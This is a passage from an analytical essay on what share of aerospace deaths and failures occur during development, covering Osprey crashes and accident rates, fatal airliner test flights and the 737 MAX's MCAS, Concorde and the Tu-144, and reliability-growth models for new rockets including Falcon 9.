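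News reports from 2026 describe more Osprey accidents but no deaths. In July an engine caught fire as an Osprey took off from Mesa, Arizona (Kime, 2026, *Marine Corps MV-22 Osprey suffers engine fire during Air Force training exercise*). In October another landed hard and burst into flames in North Carolina, injuring four people (Casiano, 2026, *Marine Corps Osprey catches fire during exercise in North Carolina; 4 injured*). The Marine Corps is investigating that crash (Rothenberger, 2026, *Marine Corps investigates Osprey crash in Bladen Lakes State Forest*).

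### Why 46 per cent is fragile

Nearly two-thirds of the development deaths happened in one accident. The Osprey that crashed at Marana was simulating a rescue, with 15 Marines in the back and a crew of four. The decision to carry passengers in an aircraft not yet approved raised development's share of the deaths more than any mechanical fault did. If the aircraft had carried only its crew, development would account for 15 of 50 deaths, or 30 per cent.

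Development accounts for 3 of the Osprey's 13 fatal accidents, or 23 per cent, which is half its share of the deaths. The fatal accidents in development killed 10 people each on average, and those in service about 3. In spaceflight, by contrast, development accounts for a larger share of fatal accidents than of deaths.

The count of development deaths also depends on who was operating the aircraft. Aviation Safety Network's *Bell-Boeing V-22 Osprey*, a list of accidents, names the manufacturer Bell as the operator in 1992 but Marine Corps units, one of them a training squadron, for the two crashes in 2000. If development ends when the manufacturer hands over the product, only the 7 deaths of 1992 count, which is 11 per cent of the total. The approval date is the better dividing line here, because the Marines were still finding out whether the aircraft could do its job, but 23 of the 30 development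 deaths are included only because of that choice.

The share has also been falling quickly. At the end of 2021 it was 30 of 45, or 67 per cent. Then four accidents in less than two years killed 20 people. The share will probably keep falling, since the Marine Corps received the 359th and last of its Ospreys only in July 2026 (Sampson, 2026, *US Marine Corps welcomes delivery of final MV-22B Osprey*) and intends to fly the aircraft until 2055. If Osprey deaths continue at the 2015 to 2024 rate of about 26 a decade, the share will be near 20 per cent by then.

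### How much deadlier was testing?

American forces measure safety in accidents per 100,000 flight hours. The most serious category, Class A, covers any accident that causes a death or permanent total disability, destroys an aircraft, or does at least $2 million of damage. The Congressional Research Service gives the number and rate of these accidents for fiscal years 2015 to 2024. Dividing the number by the rate gives the hours flown, and dividing the deaths in the table above by those hours gives a death rate.

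| Fiscal years 2015–2024 | Marine Corps Ospreys | Air Force Ospreys |
|---|---|---|
| Flight hours | about 430,000 | about 95,000 |
| Class A accidents per 100,000 hours | 2.56 | 11.55 |
| The same rate for all the service's aircraft | 2.67 | 1.65 |
| Fatal accidents | 6 | 1 |
| Fatal accidents per 100,000 hours | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Deaths per 100,000 hours | 4.2 | 8.4 |

The official Class A accident rate per flight hour was more than four times as high for the Air Force's Osprey as for the Marine Corps'. Their fatal accident rates were about equal. The Air Force's death rate was twice as high, entirely because of the crash off Japan. One accident in 95,000 hours is as weak a basis for a rate as the X-15's one death in 199 flights.

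Together, the two services had about 5 deaths per 100,000 hours. The hours flown in development are missing from this comparison, but testing must have been far deadlier per hour. To match the service rate, the Osprey would have had to fly about 600,000 hours during development, when 30 people died. A fleet of several hundred took ten years to fly 525,000 hours. The Marine Corps had only eight Ospreys when it grounded them in December 2000, and there were even fewer prototypes before that. If the aircraft flew 20,000 hours before approval, a figure chosen only for illustration, the rate was 150 deaths per 100,000 hours, or 30 times the later one.

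With 30 Osprey deaths in testing and 35 in service, the formula S = R / (R + X) gives R = 0.86X for any number of hours. R is the death rate per hour of testing divided by the rate per hour of service, and X is the ratio of service hours to test hours. Testing's share of the deaths, S, is close to half because these two large ratios happen to be nearly equal.

The Osprey has not become steadily safer in service either, although reliability growth would lead one to expect it. Diana Moldafsky, a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, gave the recent figures in the testimony *Osprey Aircraft* (2026). They combine Class A accidents with the next category down, which starts at $600,000 of damage. The Marine Corps rate rose from an average of 8.6 per 100,000 hours in 2015–2022 to 13.9 in 2023–2024, and the Air Force rate rose from 51 to 89. The 2023–2024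 figures are based on only 18 accidents, but the rate rose in both services.

Marine Corps officials argue that the Osprey's record is comparable to that of their other aircraft, and the Class A rates in the table support this. But the Marine Osprey was among the ten worst of 21 Navy and Marine aircraft types by the wider measure in nine years out of ten, as Moldafsky testified.

### Which faults came back

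Most of the faults that killed people during the Osprey's development have not caused deaths since. In 1992 flammable liquid collected in the right nacelle and caught fire, and engineers later added a titanium firewall to protect the driveshaft. At Marana the Osprey was descending at more than 2,000 feet per minute, over twice its permitted rate, with little forward speed. The right rotor suddenly lost lift because it was descending quickly into its own downwash, a condition called vortex ring state, and the aircraft rolled over. The Osprey now has a warning light and a recorded voice to alert pilots when they descend too fast.

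In December 2000, a bundle of wires on a V-22 Osprey rubbed through a hydraulic line. The leak set off an alert, and the pilot pressed the reset button eight times. An undetected error in the control software made the aircraft slow down with each press until it crashed. Engineers later changed the wiring and the hydraulic lines.

Milder versions of these problems returned. Several Ospreys had nacelle fires in 2006 and 2007, some because a jammed air-filtering device caused hydraulic leaks. A high rate of descent contributed to the 2010 crash in Afghanistan, although the Air Force ruled out vortex ring state.

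The two worst accidents in service had mechanical causes that the fatal test accidents had not involved. In the June 2022 crash, the clutches that pass engine power to the rotors slipped and then suddenly re-engaged on both sides of the aircraft. Investigators never found the root cause, but the fault had occurred in aircraft whose clutch assemblies had flown more than 800 hours. Those in the aircraft that crashed had flown more than 2,000. The programme now replaces the assemblies at 800 hours. A small test fleet may never put that many hours on a clutch, so a fault that comes with wear can go undetected during development even with careful testing.

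In November 2023 a gear fractured inside an Osprey's left gearbox. The pilot had received repeated warnings of metal chips in the oil, and the accident board faulted him for not landing sooner. Moldafsky told Congress that investigators also found that the Osprey programme office had assessed the gearbox's dangers earlier but had not passed on what it learned.

Crews had also known about the slipping clutches for years, much as engineers had known about the Shuttle's seals and foam. Marine Ospreys had 16 cases between 2010 and the 2022 crash. In June 2025 the programme office still had 28 unresolved safety risks specific to the Osprey, with a median age of about nine years. Fixing the aircraft's problems will take at least another decade, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy and GAO Reports Fault Material Issues, Poor Coordination Between Services* (2025).

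The share of Osprey accidents attributed to the aircraft itself depends on what one counts. Moldafsky classed 138 of the 242 reported causes of serious Osprey accidents as human error and 73 as part failures. A Navy review described by The Aviationist found that part failures caused or contributed to 7 of the 12 Class A accidents since 2022. These findings can both be right, because an accident can have many causes and the Navy looked only at recent years.

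Two British test engineers, Ridgway and Robinson, disagree about whether accidents in testing recur. Ridgway thinks an accident is very unlikely to recur once testers have understood it correctly, but that understanding can be hard to reach. When the landing gear of a military trainer failed on touchdown, investigators blamed the novice pilot for not locking a lever. It happened twice more before anyone realised that the bump of landing could knock the lever loose. Robinson thinks the same human mistakes keep recurring, partly because testers have similar training and backgrounds. The Osprey's record partly supports both views. Nobody has died since 2000 from the faults that engineers fixed after the test crashes, but errors of judgement close to the ground have killed people in both development and routine use. The landing-gear failures are also a reason to treat the figure of 138 human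 errors with some caution.

### Military test flying as a whole

Three aircraft are a small sample, and they are famous partly because of their accidents. The fatality rate for all military test flying, by decade, would be a better guide.

The Flight Test Safety Committee's list gives deaths but no flight hours. It is a valuable record of causes, but its compilers drew on newspapers and personal knowledge as well as official reports, and it is unreliable even for counting deaths. For a Russian Ka-50 helicopter that crashed in 1998, it gives only an "X" for the numbers of crew and deaths. It dates the crash of an F-20 fighter in South Korea to October 1994, ten years too late. Its entries for 2000 cover four accidents with four deaths but omit the two Osprey crashes that killed 23 people that year. The compilers may not have counted those as test flights, since Marine units were flying the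 aircraft.

Popular accounts of Edwards Air Force Base in California, where both the X-15 and the XB-70 flew, often emphasize how many pilots died there in the 1950s. Like the hang-gliding statistic, those death tolls mean little without the number of flights. They would also need a separate count for test pilots, since other pilots used the base too.

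## Airliners: test flights against passenger service

Airlines count their flights, so their fatal accident rates can be calculated. Nobody has published such rates for military test flying. By Boeing's count, Western-built commercial jets made 998 million departures from 1959 through 2025 and had 645 fatal accidents, about one for every 1.5 million departures. Those accidents killed 30,434 people on board and 1,282 on the ground or in other aircraft.

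Deaths during testing are much less well documented. The count has to rely on accident reports and an incomplete list kept by test engineers, which together record about 22 deaths, or less than 0.1 per cent of the total.

### Flights without passengers

Some of the flights that Boeing does count sound like tests.

| Type of flight | Fatal accidents | Deaths on board | Deaths outside | Deaths per fatal accident |
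|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | 517 | 29,955 | 818 | 60 |
| Cargo | 86 | 289 | 398 | 8 |
| Maintenance test, ferry, positioning, training and demonstration | 42 | 190 | 66 | 6 |

The flights in the last row had 6.5 per cent of the fatal accidents but only 0.8 per cent of the deaths, because so few people were aboard. Cargo flights are ordinary commercial work, yet cargo jets have a similar gap, with 13 per cent of the fatal accidents and 2 per cent of the deaths, so a lack of passengers is enough to explain it.

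Boeing does not publish the number of departures for each type of flight, so these figures are not enough to tell whether a training flight is more dangerous than a passenger flight. Crashes in this group have become rare, probably in part because airlines now do most of their riskier training in simulators. From 2016 to 2025 the group had one of the 306 accidents, and nobody died in it.

### The crashes that Boeing leaves out

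Boeing's definition of an accident excludes anything that results from an experimental flight test, so none of those 42 accidents happened while a manufacturer was testing a new design. Calculating the share of deaths that occurred during development from Boeing's figures alone would therefore give zero, however many test crews had died.

Boeing lists two fatal hull losses for the Airbus A330, which matches the two fatal crashes in airline service, Air France 447 in 2009 and Afriqiyah Airways 771 in 2010. Its total therefore excludes the A330 that crashed on a test flight at Toulouse in 1994, killing seven people.

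Other exclusions make the number of deaths in service too low. Boeing omits hijackings, sabotage and military attacks, as well as all jets built in the Soviet Union, its successor states and China. It also omits accidents that investigators have not yet been able to classify, such as the crash of Air India 171, which killed 260 people in June 2025.

### Five fatal test crashes

The Flight Test Safety Committee's list, which stops in 2011, has five fatal crashes of Western-built jet airliners on test flights.

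| Date | Aircraft | What the crew was testing | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1963 | BAC One-Eleven | Stalls | 7 |
| June 1966 | Hawker Siddeley Trident | Stalls, on a newly built aircraft | 4 |
| February 1972 | VFW 614 | Probably flutter (a destructive vibration) | 1 |
| July 1993 | Canadair Regional Jet | Sideslip at low speed | 3 |
| June 1994 | Airbus A330 | Climb with a simulated engine failure | 7 |

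Fourteen of the 22 people died in similar accidents involving a deep stall, or superstall, in the One-Eleven, the Trident and the Regional Jet. All three aircraft have their engines at the back and the horizontal tail on top of the fin. If the nose rises too far in a stall, disturbed air from the wing can cover the tail and leave the elevators unable to push the nose back down.

The One-Eleven had made only 78 flights, totalling 81 hours, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Loss of control Accident BAC One-Eleven 200AB G-ASHG, Tuesday 22 October 1963*. During the fifth stall of its last flight, it stopped responding to the elevators. It came down so flat that it moved forward only about 70 feet (21 metres) after hitting the ground, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. Three test pilots and four engineers died.

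Ten months later, another One-Eleven crash-landed because its pilot mistakenly thought it was in a deep stall. He saw a high rate of descent and released a tail parachute meant for that emergency, although the aircraft was flying at more than 200 knots. He landed in a wet meadow with the wheels up, and all four people aboard survived.

The Trident crew was following an agreed schedule of stalls, first with the protective systems working and then with them switched off. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the pilot waited too long to recover, and the aircraft spun down for about a minute and a half. The Regional Jet had a recovery parachute, but the crew fired it before it was anchored to the aircraft.

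These three crashes span thirty years, which supports Robinson over Ridgway in their debate about whether testers repeat old accidents. The same hazard also killed passengers in June 1972, when a British European Airways Trident stalled soon after leaving Heathrow and all 118 people aboard died.

### What went wrong at Toulouse

The A330 crashed 45 seconds after liftoff. Australian Aviation's *Newsdesk* (1994) lists the difficulties the crew had set up together: a centre of gravity far to the rear, simulated left-engine and hydraulic failures, and the autopilot flying with the nose 28 degrees up. It adds that the crash had raised doubts about doing such tests so close to the ground.

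The Independent reported that the inquiry found no failure of the aircraft, its engines or its equipment. The inquiry blamed an autopilot altitude setting that the crew had left too low, the wrong engine thrust and the steep climb, and said that Airbus's chief test pilot, Nick Warner, had been slow to react. The Flight Test Safety Committee puts more weight on the design. As the autopilot began to level off at the selected altitude, its control rules let the speed fall below the minimum needed to control the aircraft. Both accounts can be right, because an autopilot can work as designed and still cause a crash.

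The flight was partly a demonstration for a customer, the airline Alitalia. Two of the dead were Alitalia pilots, and the other five worked for Airbus.

It seems right to count these seven deaths under development, although A330s with other engines were already carrying passengers. The plane that crashed had Pratt & Whitney engines, and no airline was flying that version yet, according to The Moscow Times' *Airbus Explodes in Test*. Officials had approved that version for landings in poor visibility, and the crew was preparing to certify its autopilot for even worse visibility, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives.

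### An estimate of the share

When the 22 test deaths are added to the 31,716 in Boeing's record, development accounts for 0.07 per cent of all deaths, or about one in 1,400. It accounts for 5 of the 650 fatal accidents, or 0.8 per cent. This share is about ten times as high because the test crashes killed an average of 4 or 5 people each, while the accidents in Boeing's record killed an average of 49.

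A stricter count would leave out the Trident, which had been in airline service since 1964. It would also leave out the VFW 614 and the early Regional Jet, which are lighter than the 60,000-pound (27-tonne) minimum for Boeing's record. That leaves 14 deaths, or 0.04 per cent.

A looser count would add two crashes from 1959. In one, the first production aircraft of a new version of the Boeing 707 was on a flight that combined customer acceptance with crew training. It rolled 40 to 60 degrees in an exercise with a limit of 25, and the roll tore off three of its engines. Four of the eight people aboard died. In the other, the East German Model 152, a jet airliner that never entered service, crashed on its way to a planned flyby for the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, killing five people by the committee's count. Including them raises the total to 31 deaths, or 0.1 per cent.

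The list surely has gaps. It also seems to count at least one crash twice, since it gives a Russian crash of 5 July 1993 under two aircraft types and two names for the same airfield. But even if the list missed half of all the deaths, the share would be only 0.2 per cent. For the share to reach 1 per cent, about 320 people would have to have died in testing. That would mean the committee never heard about more than 60 fatal jet airliner crashes, which is hard to believe.

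The definition of development affects the answer more than missing crashes do. Counting all of Boeing's maintenance, training and similar flights as development raises the share to 0.9 per cent. Counting a type's early service as development could raise it much further, because many fatal hull losses involved older designs. Types that airlines no longer fly, such as the Comet, the 707 and the early 747s, had 211 of the 520 fatal hull losses but made only about 7 per cent of the departures. If their whole service life counted as development, its share of fatal hull losses would be around 41 per cent. That definition is too broad, because some of these types flew for decades.

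Per flight, testing was still far more dangerous than service. With five fatal crashes, testing would match the accident rate in service only if manufacturers had made nearly 8 million test flights, and they cannot have made anywhere near that many.

Business jets are counted separately because Boeing's record doesn't include them, so it gives no service deaths to compare with the test deaths. The committee lists at least 13 deaths in seven business-jet test crashes. The worst was in April 2011 at Roswell, New Mexico, when one wing of a Gulfstream G650 dropped during a takeoff with a simulated engine failure. The wingtip hit the ground, the aircraft ran off the runway and burned, and all four people aboard died.

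Test crews on older airliners were sometimes larger. A Boeing Stratoliner broke up near Mount Rainier in March 1939 during a demonstration for the Dutch airline KLM, killing 11 people. A Bristol Britannia, a turboprop airliner, crashed on a test flight in England in November 1957, killing 15. No test of a Western-built jet airliner on the list killed more than seven people, and none after 1994 killed anyone. The latest fatal jet airliner crash on the list was in March 2011, when an Antonov An-148 broke up in flight over Russia, killing all six people aboard.

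### Concorde and the Tu-144

Only two supersonic airliners have carried paying passengers, the British-French Concorde and the Soviet Tupolev Tu-144. None of the deaths in Concorde accidents occurred during development, whereas all of those in Tu-144 accidents did.

Nobody died in Concorde's test programme, which took more than 5,000 flight hours. The Flight Test Safety Committee lists one incident, from about 1971, in which guide vanes broke off during an icing test and went through an engine. Concorde began carrying passengers in January 1976 and flew for more than 24 years without a death. With no deaths in testing or service, its share was undefined until 25 July 2000, when an Air France Concorde ran over a strip of metal while taking off from Paris. A tyre burst, debris ruptured a fuel tank, and the fire and crash killed 109 people on board and 4 on the ground. Tyres had burst on Concordes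 many times before, and in a few cases debris had punctured a tank.

The Tu-144's first fatal crash was at the Paris Air Show on 3 June 1973. After a low pass along the runway, the pilot pulled up steeply. One of the small wings near the nose came off and punctured a fuel tank, and the aircraft fell on the village of Goussainville, killing six people on board and eight villagers. The authorities never released an official cause. One theory is that the pilot pushed the nose down sharply to avoid a French aircraft that was there to take photographs.

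In May 1978 a newer version, the Tu-144D, caught fire on a test flight and crash-landed, killing two engineers. All 16 deaths occurred before the version involved was approved. As with the XB-70, someone who classified deaths by purpose might object that an air show is not a test. That would exclude the 14 air show deaths from the development count, but they still did not occur in passenger service.

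The Tu-144 had no deaths in passenger service because it made so few passenger flights. Aeroflot, the Soviet airline, flew only 55 between November 1977 and June 1978. Even if each flight had carried a 1 in 100 risk of a fatal crash, which is very high for an airliner, there would have been a 58 per cent chance of completing all 55 without one.

Concorde crashed once in more than 80,000 flights. That is a fatal accident rate of roughly 12 per million flights, compared with 0.65 for all the jets in Boeing's record, although one crash is a weak basis for a rate. The shares of deaths that occurred during development, 0 and 100 per cent, mostly reflect how much each aircraft flew.

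### What the 737 MAX tests did not exercise

The Boeing 737 MAX also completed testing without a death, and the FAA certified it on 8 March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea and killed 189 people. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa and killed 157. The MAX's development share is therefore zero. The two crashes account for 31 per cent of all on-board deaths in Boeing's record for 2016 to 2025.

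Both crashes involved software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX's engines are larger than those of the previous 737 and tend to push the nose up in some conditions. MCAS countered this by tilting the stabilizer, the horizontal surface of the tail, to bring the nose down. It relied on a single sensor to measure the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air. If the pilots corrected the movement but the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. When the FAA (2021) reviewed the redesigned aircraft, it put the single sensor and the repeated commands at the top of its list of safety issues.

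On the Lion Air flight, the faulty left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew countered all but the last few of these movements. On the Ethiopian flight, the sensors disagreed by 59 degrees. The crew stopped MCAS by switching off the electric trim, but the aircraft was already trimmed nose-down. About half a minute before impact, they apparently switched the trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

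Tests of MCAS working normally would not have revealed this danger. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, reports no concerns about how the high-speed function of MCAS behaved when nothing had failed.

Boeing considered that MCAS might activate by mistake, and it tested this with pilots in a simulator. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, reports in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing's engineers made the simulated stabilizer move as MCAS would move it, but did not simulate the sensor fault that would cause the movement. On a real flight, a false sensor reading also makes the control column shake to warn of a stall and sets off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The pilots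 on the accident flights therefore faced several alarms with no obvious sign of which mattered most, instead of the one clear problem given to the pilots in the simulator.

Boeing had assumed, as FAA guidance allowed, that pilots would quickly recognise the movement and follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer. Because of this assumption, Boeing rated the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", so the design had to meet less demanding safety requirements.

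Three crews faced the fault in service, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. One of them was flying the Lion Air aircraft on the flight before it crashed. Those pilots turned off the electric trim, turned it back on, saw the problem return and turned it off again. They landed safely and reported the alerts to an engineer, but the aircraft took off again with the fault. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, said the assumptions behind the certification did not match what these crews experienced.

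The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the simulator's manual trim wheel did not reproduce the forces on the real wheel, which pilots must turn by hand once they have switched off the electric trim.

Boeing also changed MCAS late in development. The company had designed it for high-speed turns, and in March 2016 decided to extend it to low speeds. Pilots tried the new version in the simulator, and Boeing kept the same hazard rating but did not update some of the certification documents to describe the change. The FAA had delegated much of the approval work to a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people. An FAA office with 24 engineers oversaw that unit. The panel believed, though this cannot be tested, that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

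More ordinary test flights would probably not have exposed the fault. The MAX had crashed twice in roughly half a million flights when regulators grounded it, or about once per 250,000 flights. At that rate, a programme of 5,000 test flights would have had about a 2 per cent chance of such a crash. To expose the fault, engineers would have had to create the sensor failure on purpose, with pilots who did not know what was coming. The A330 crew at Toulouse died while simulating failures in a real aircraft near the ground, but Boeing could have done this in a simulator without risking anyone.

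The NTSB worried that other airliners might have the same weakness, because Boeing used these assumptions for all its models and the FAA's guidance also applied to other manufacturers. It recommended that the FAA have manufacturers recheck their designs. Still, the low accident rates of most modern airliners suggest that pilots usually cope with failures, or that such failures are very rare.

Boeing has since changed the software, and the MAX had no more recorded fatal accidents through the end of 2025. Because of its two earlier crashes, its rate is still 0.27 fatal hull losses per million departures, about three times that of the previous generation of 737s.

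## Rockets: launch failures by flight number, and deaths on the ground

Rockets fail often enough to chart how the risk changes from one flight to the next, whereas airliners have crashed too seldom in testing to do the same. From 1957 to 1999, 390 of the world's 4,378 launches failed, about one in eleven, according to Benjamin and colleagues. Few of those rockets carried people, so most of the failures killed nobody, and some of the worst rocket disasters happened before liftoff. Launch failures and deaths therefore need separate counts.

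### A new rocket's first ten flights

*Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018) estimates how likely a new rocket is to fail on its first flight and how quickly that risk falls with later flights. Probabilistic risk assessments are a poor guide to early flights because they usually describe a mature vehicle, after testing and use have exposed most of the design errors. Cross and Vesely used a database of launches from 1980 to 2017. In a talk on the paper, they explained that the database grew out of work on range safety, the protection of people on the ground from rockets that go wrong.

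The sample covers the first two flights of each new American rocket, limited to flights by developers with at least five successful launches behind them. Of these 151 flights, 15 failed, or 1 in 10, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 1 in 16 to 1 in 7. A lost mission counted as a failure even if the rocket survived.

A rocket with more engines has more that can go wrong, so they also sorted the 15 failures by the part that failed. For each type of part, they divided the number of failures by the number flown to get a failure rate, then applied these rates to a hypothetical two-stage rocket.

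| Part | Failures / parts flown | Number on the hypothetical rocket | Chance of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avionics (flight electronics and software) | 2 / 151 | 1 | 1.3% |
| First-stage liquid engines | 2 / 203 | 3 | 2.9% |
| Solid-fuel motors | 1 / 161 | 2 | 1.2% |
| Upper-stage liquid engines | 3 / 148 | 2 | 4.0% |
| Separation of the stages | 3 / 220 | 1 | 1.4% |
| Separation of the fairing (the nose cover) | 3 / 149 | 1 | 2.0% |
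| Steering of the engines' thrust | 1 / 512 | 7 | 1.4% |

The chance that at least one of these goes wrong is 0.134, or about 1 in 7.5. This is higher than the average of 1 in 10 because the hypothetical rocket is more complex than most. The figure is rough because each row is based on one to three failures. The calculation also assumes that the parts fail independently, but Cross and Vesely warn that systemic errors can make several failures more likely at once.

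They then compared the rockets' records by flight number. Failures became rarer over the first ten flights and looked more or less random after that, so they considered a rocket mature after ten flights.

| Flights already made | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of failure on the next | 0.134 | 0.070 | 0.048 | 0.036 | 0.024 | 0.013 |

Ground testing and proven parts can substitute for some of those flights. In one example, Cross and Vesely credited the solid motors, the upper-stage engines and part of the steering system with five earlier flights, which lowered the estimated risk on the first launch by a third, to about 0.09. They caution that a rocket with new technology may fail in ways that no earlier rocket has.

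### How many failures come early

The estimates for the first ten flights add up to 0.41 expected failures per rocket. If the risk then stays at 0.013 per flight, the other 90 flights in a 100-flight programme add 1.17 expected failures, and the first ten account for 26 per cent of the total. In a 500-flight programme, the later flights add 6.37, and the first ten account for 6 per cent. If every flight were equally risky, the first ten would account for 10 per cent of failures in the shorter programme and 2 per cent in the longer one.

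The early flights matter much more for predicting when the *first* failure will come than for predicting when most failures will come. The probability that a rocket gets through its first ten flights without a failure is 0.866 × 0.930 × … × 0.985, or about 0.653, so the chance of at least one failure in those flights is 0.347. The chance of at least one in 100 flights is 0.799. If a rocket fails within 100 flights, the chance that its first failure comes in the first ten is therefore 0.347 / 0.799, or about 43 per cent. In a 500-flight programme it is 35 per cent.

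Both calculations assume that the risk stops falling after ten flights, and both use estimates that Cross and Vesely made for a rocket with no failures so far. Those estimates fit the first-failure calculation exactly, since every earlier flight is a success. They fit the total less well, because a rocket that fails on its second flight, for example, may be worse than average, though its engineers will also fix the fault.

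Cross and Vesely give no formula for the decline, but 0.148 / (1.1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of flights already made, reproduces all their values to within 0.001. Statisticians get a formula of this shape when they start with a tentative guess about a rocket's risk and revise it after each success, even if the rocket never changes. Some of the decline may therefore reflect growing confidence in rockets that have done well, rather than engineers removing faults.

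This matters for the 26 per cent but much less for the timing of the first failure. If some rockets were good and others bad, and none ever improved, the bad ones would fail early, so first failures would cluster in the opening flights. But the bad rockets would keep failing, so the first ten flights of a 100-flight programme would have only 10 per cent of the failures.

If the risk does fall and keeps following the formula beyond ten flights, 55 per cent of the failures in 100 flights come in the first ten. The chance that the first failure, if there is one, comes in those ten flights rises from 43 to 65 per cent.

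### What counts as a new rocket

Cross and Vesely count a rocket as new if it has a significant modification, such as a different upper stage or booster arrangement. Their sample includes dozens of variants of the Delta and Atlas, two American rocket families that date from the 1950s and 1960s. Many of these variants used mostly familiar hardware on their "first flights".

The Space Review's *First flight facts* uses a stricter definition of a new rocket, which excludes any derived directly from an existing one. By that definition, only 29 new rockets made a first flight between January 1980 and March 2002. Fourteen of those flights (48 per cent) failed, compared with about 6 per cent of all launches since 1980.

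| | First flights that failed | Second flights that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced companies | 33% | 38% |
| Novice companies | 73% | 57% |

Experienced companies did no better on their second flights than on their first, which counts against rapid learning, although with so few launches it may be chance. Novices' failure rate fell to 33 per cent on the third flight. The Space Review attributes this as much to companies dropping out after two failures as to learning. Across all new rockets, the failure rate stayed at least twice the general average for at least the first eight launches.

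The Aerospace Corporation (2019), a research organisation that predicts the reliability of American national security launches, similarly found that four of 11 small rockets failed on their first flight. Its prediction models draw on more than 800 American and European launches, and it calls experience with a rocket family one of the most significant influences on reliability. It also makes separate predictions by rocket size, because medium rockets have been more reliable than small or heavy ones.

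A rocket's first flight fails between one time in ten and one time in two, depending mostly on how new the rocket must be for the launch to count as a first flight. The figure based on the stricter definition seems better for a design that borrows little from earlier rockets, and Cross and Vesely's figure seems better for an established company's next model.

### Slower declines

In Cross and Vesely's estimates, the risk nearly halves after one flight. Benjamin and colleagues fitted a much slower decline to the Shuttle, with the risk halving about every 40 flights. The same rate of decline also fitted three older rocket programmes, whose fitted starting risks were very different: 0.72 for the closely related Soviet rockets Molniya and Soyuz, 0.43 for Atlas and 0.36 for Delta.

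Benjamin and colleagues relate the starting points to how the programmes began. The Soviet Union developed its rocket under extreme time pressure early in the Cold War, and the United States developed Atlas under somewhat less. Delta's engineers started from Thor, an existing rocket that had failed in 5 of 10 launches in its first year, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable.

They attribute the shared rate of decline to a shared policy of fixing each fault as soon as it appeared. That is plausible, but all four curves have exactly the same exponent, −0.018 per flight, so it seems more likely that one slope was applied to all four sets of data than that each set produced it independently. The curves also cover only the early part of each record, when unknown or underappreciated faults caused most of the risk.

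On these curves, the first ten flights account for 20 per cent of the failures in 100 flights, whatever the starting point. But the starting point strongly affects when a rocket first fails. A rocket on the Delta curve has a 98 per cent chance of failing at least once in its first ten flights.

Everett and Dezfuli, who had worked with Benjamin on the earlier paper, used a third kind of curve in *A Bayesian Approach to Reliability Growth Modeling Using the SpaceX Falcon 9* (2016). In their model, the chance of failure on flight *T* is α*T*^(−β), where α is the risk on the first flight and β measures how fast the risk falls. They found β between 0.41 and 0.50 for the Shuttle and two newer American rockets, Atlas V and Delta IV, and took 0.45 as the most likely value.

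| How the risk changes | Share of the failures in 100 flights that come in the first ten |
|---|---|
| It stays constant | 10% |
| It halves about every 40 flights (Benjamin and colleagues) | 20% |
| It falls as a power of the flight number, with β = 0.45 (Everett and Dezfuli) | 25% |
| It falls to 0.013 after ten flights, then stays level (Cross and Vesely) | 26% |
| It keeps falling along the formula that fits their estimates | 55% |

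Under three curves with quite different shapes, between a fifth and a quarter of the failures occur in the first ten flights. This agreement is some reassurance about the result for programmes of about 100 flights, but rockets that fly many more times are a harder test of the curves.

### Falcon 9 against the forecasts

SpaceX's Falcon 9 is the best test, because no rocket in these studies has a longer record under one name in recent decades. It had flown 707 times by the end of November 2026, not counting 14 flights of its three-core version, Falcon Heavy. Two of those 707 flights failed outright. Another, among the first five, failed partially, leaving a secondary satellite in too low an orbit. In September 2016, a Falcon 9 also exploded on the launch pad before an engine test, destroying its satellite.

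Everett and Dezfuli made their forecast after the first outright failure, on the 19th flight, in June 2015. A steel strut holding a helium bottle inside a propellant tank probably broke, and the escaping helium burst the tank. The manufacturer had certified the strut for 10,000 pounds of force, but it broke at about 2,000. Struts of this type had worked on every earlier flight. When SpaceX tested thousands of them after the accident, several failed well below their rating.

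NASA wanted to know whether Falcon 9 would become safe enough for astronauts. The agency required that the chance of a launch killing the crew be no more than 1 in 1,000. To meet that limit, the rocket would need to be 99.3 per cent reliable if the capsule's escape system worked in 85 per cent of rocket failures. Everett and Dezfuli estimated its reliability at 93.8 per cent for the next flight and forecast 95 per cent by the 40th. They calculated that even if no flight failed again, their estimate would not reach 99.3 per cent until flight 129.

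That "best case" came true. Every flight from the 20th to at least the 285th succeeded, 266 in a row. At a steady 95 per cent reliability, about 13 of them would have failed. The second outright failure came in 2024, and the failure rate over the whole record is now about 1 in 350.

The forecast was far too pessimistic, but it was reasonable given what Everett and Dezfuli knew. The rocket's record of 18 successes and then a failure would by itself have suggested that it was getting worse. They predicted improvement only because they combined that record with experience from other rockets. The model also worked as a way of learning from new flights. They calculated that a long run of successes would retrospectively raise the estimate for the 20th flight from 93.8 to 98.1 per cent.

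The estimates by Cross and Vesely also fit poorly if the risk of failure stays at 0.013 per flight after the first ten flights. They imply 9 or 10 failures in 707 flights, and the chance of two or fewer would be about 0.4 per cent. If the risk keeps falling according to the formula, the expected number is about one, which is much closer to the actual record. But Falcon 9 is atypical, because it has flown 707 times partly as a result of being reliable, and rockets with worse records seldom fly that often.

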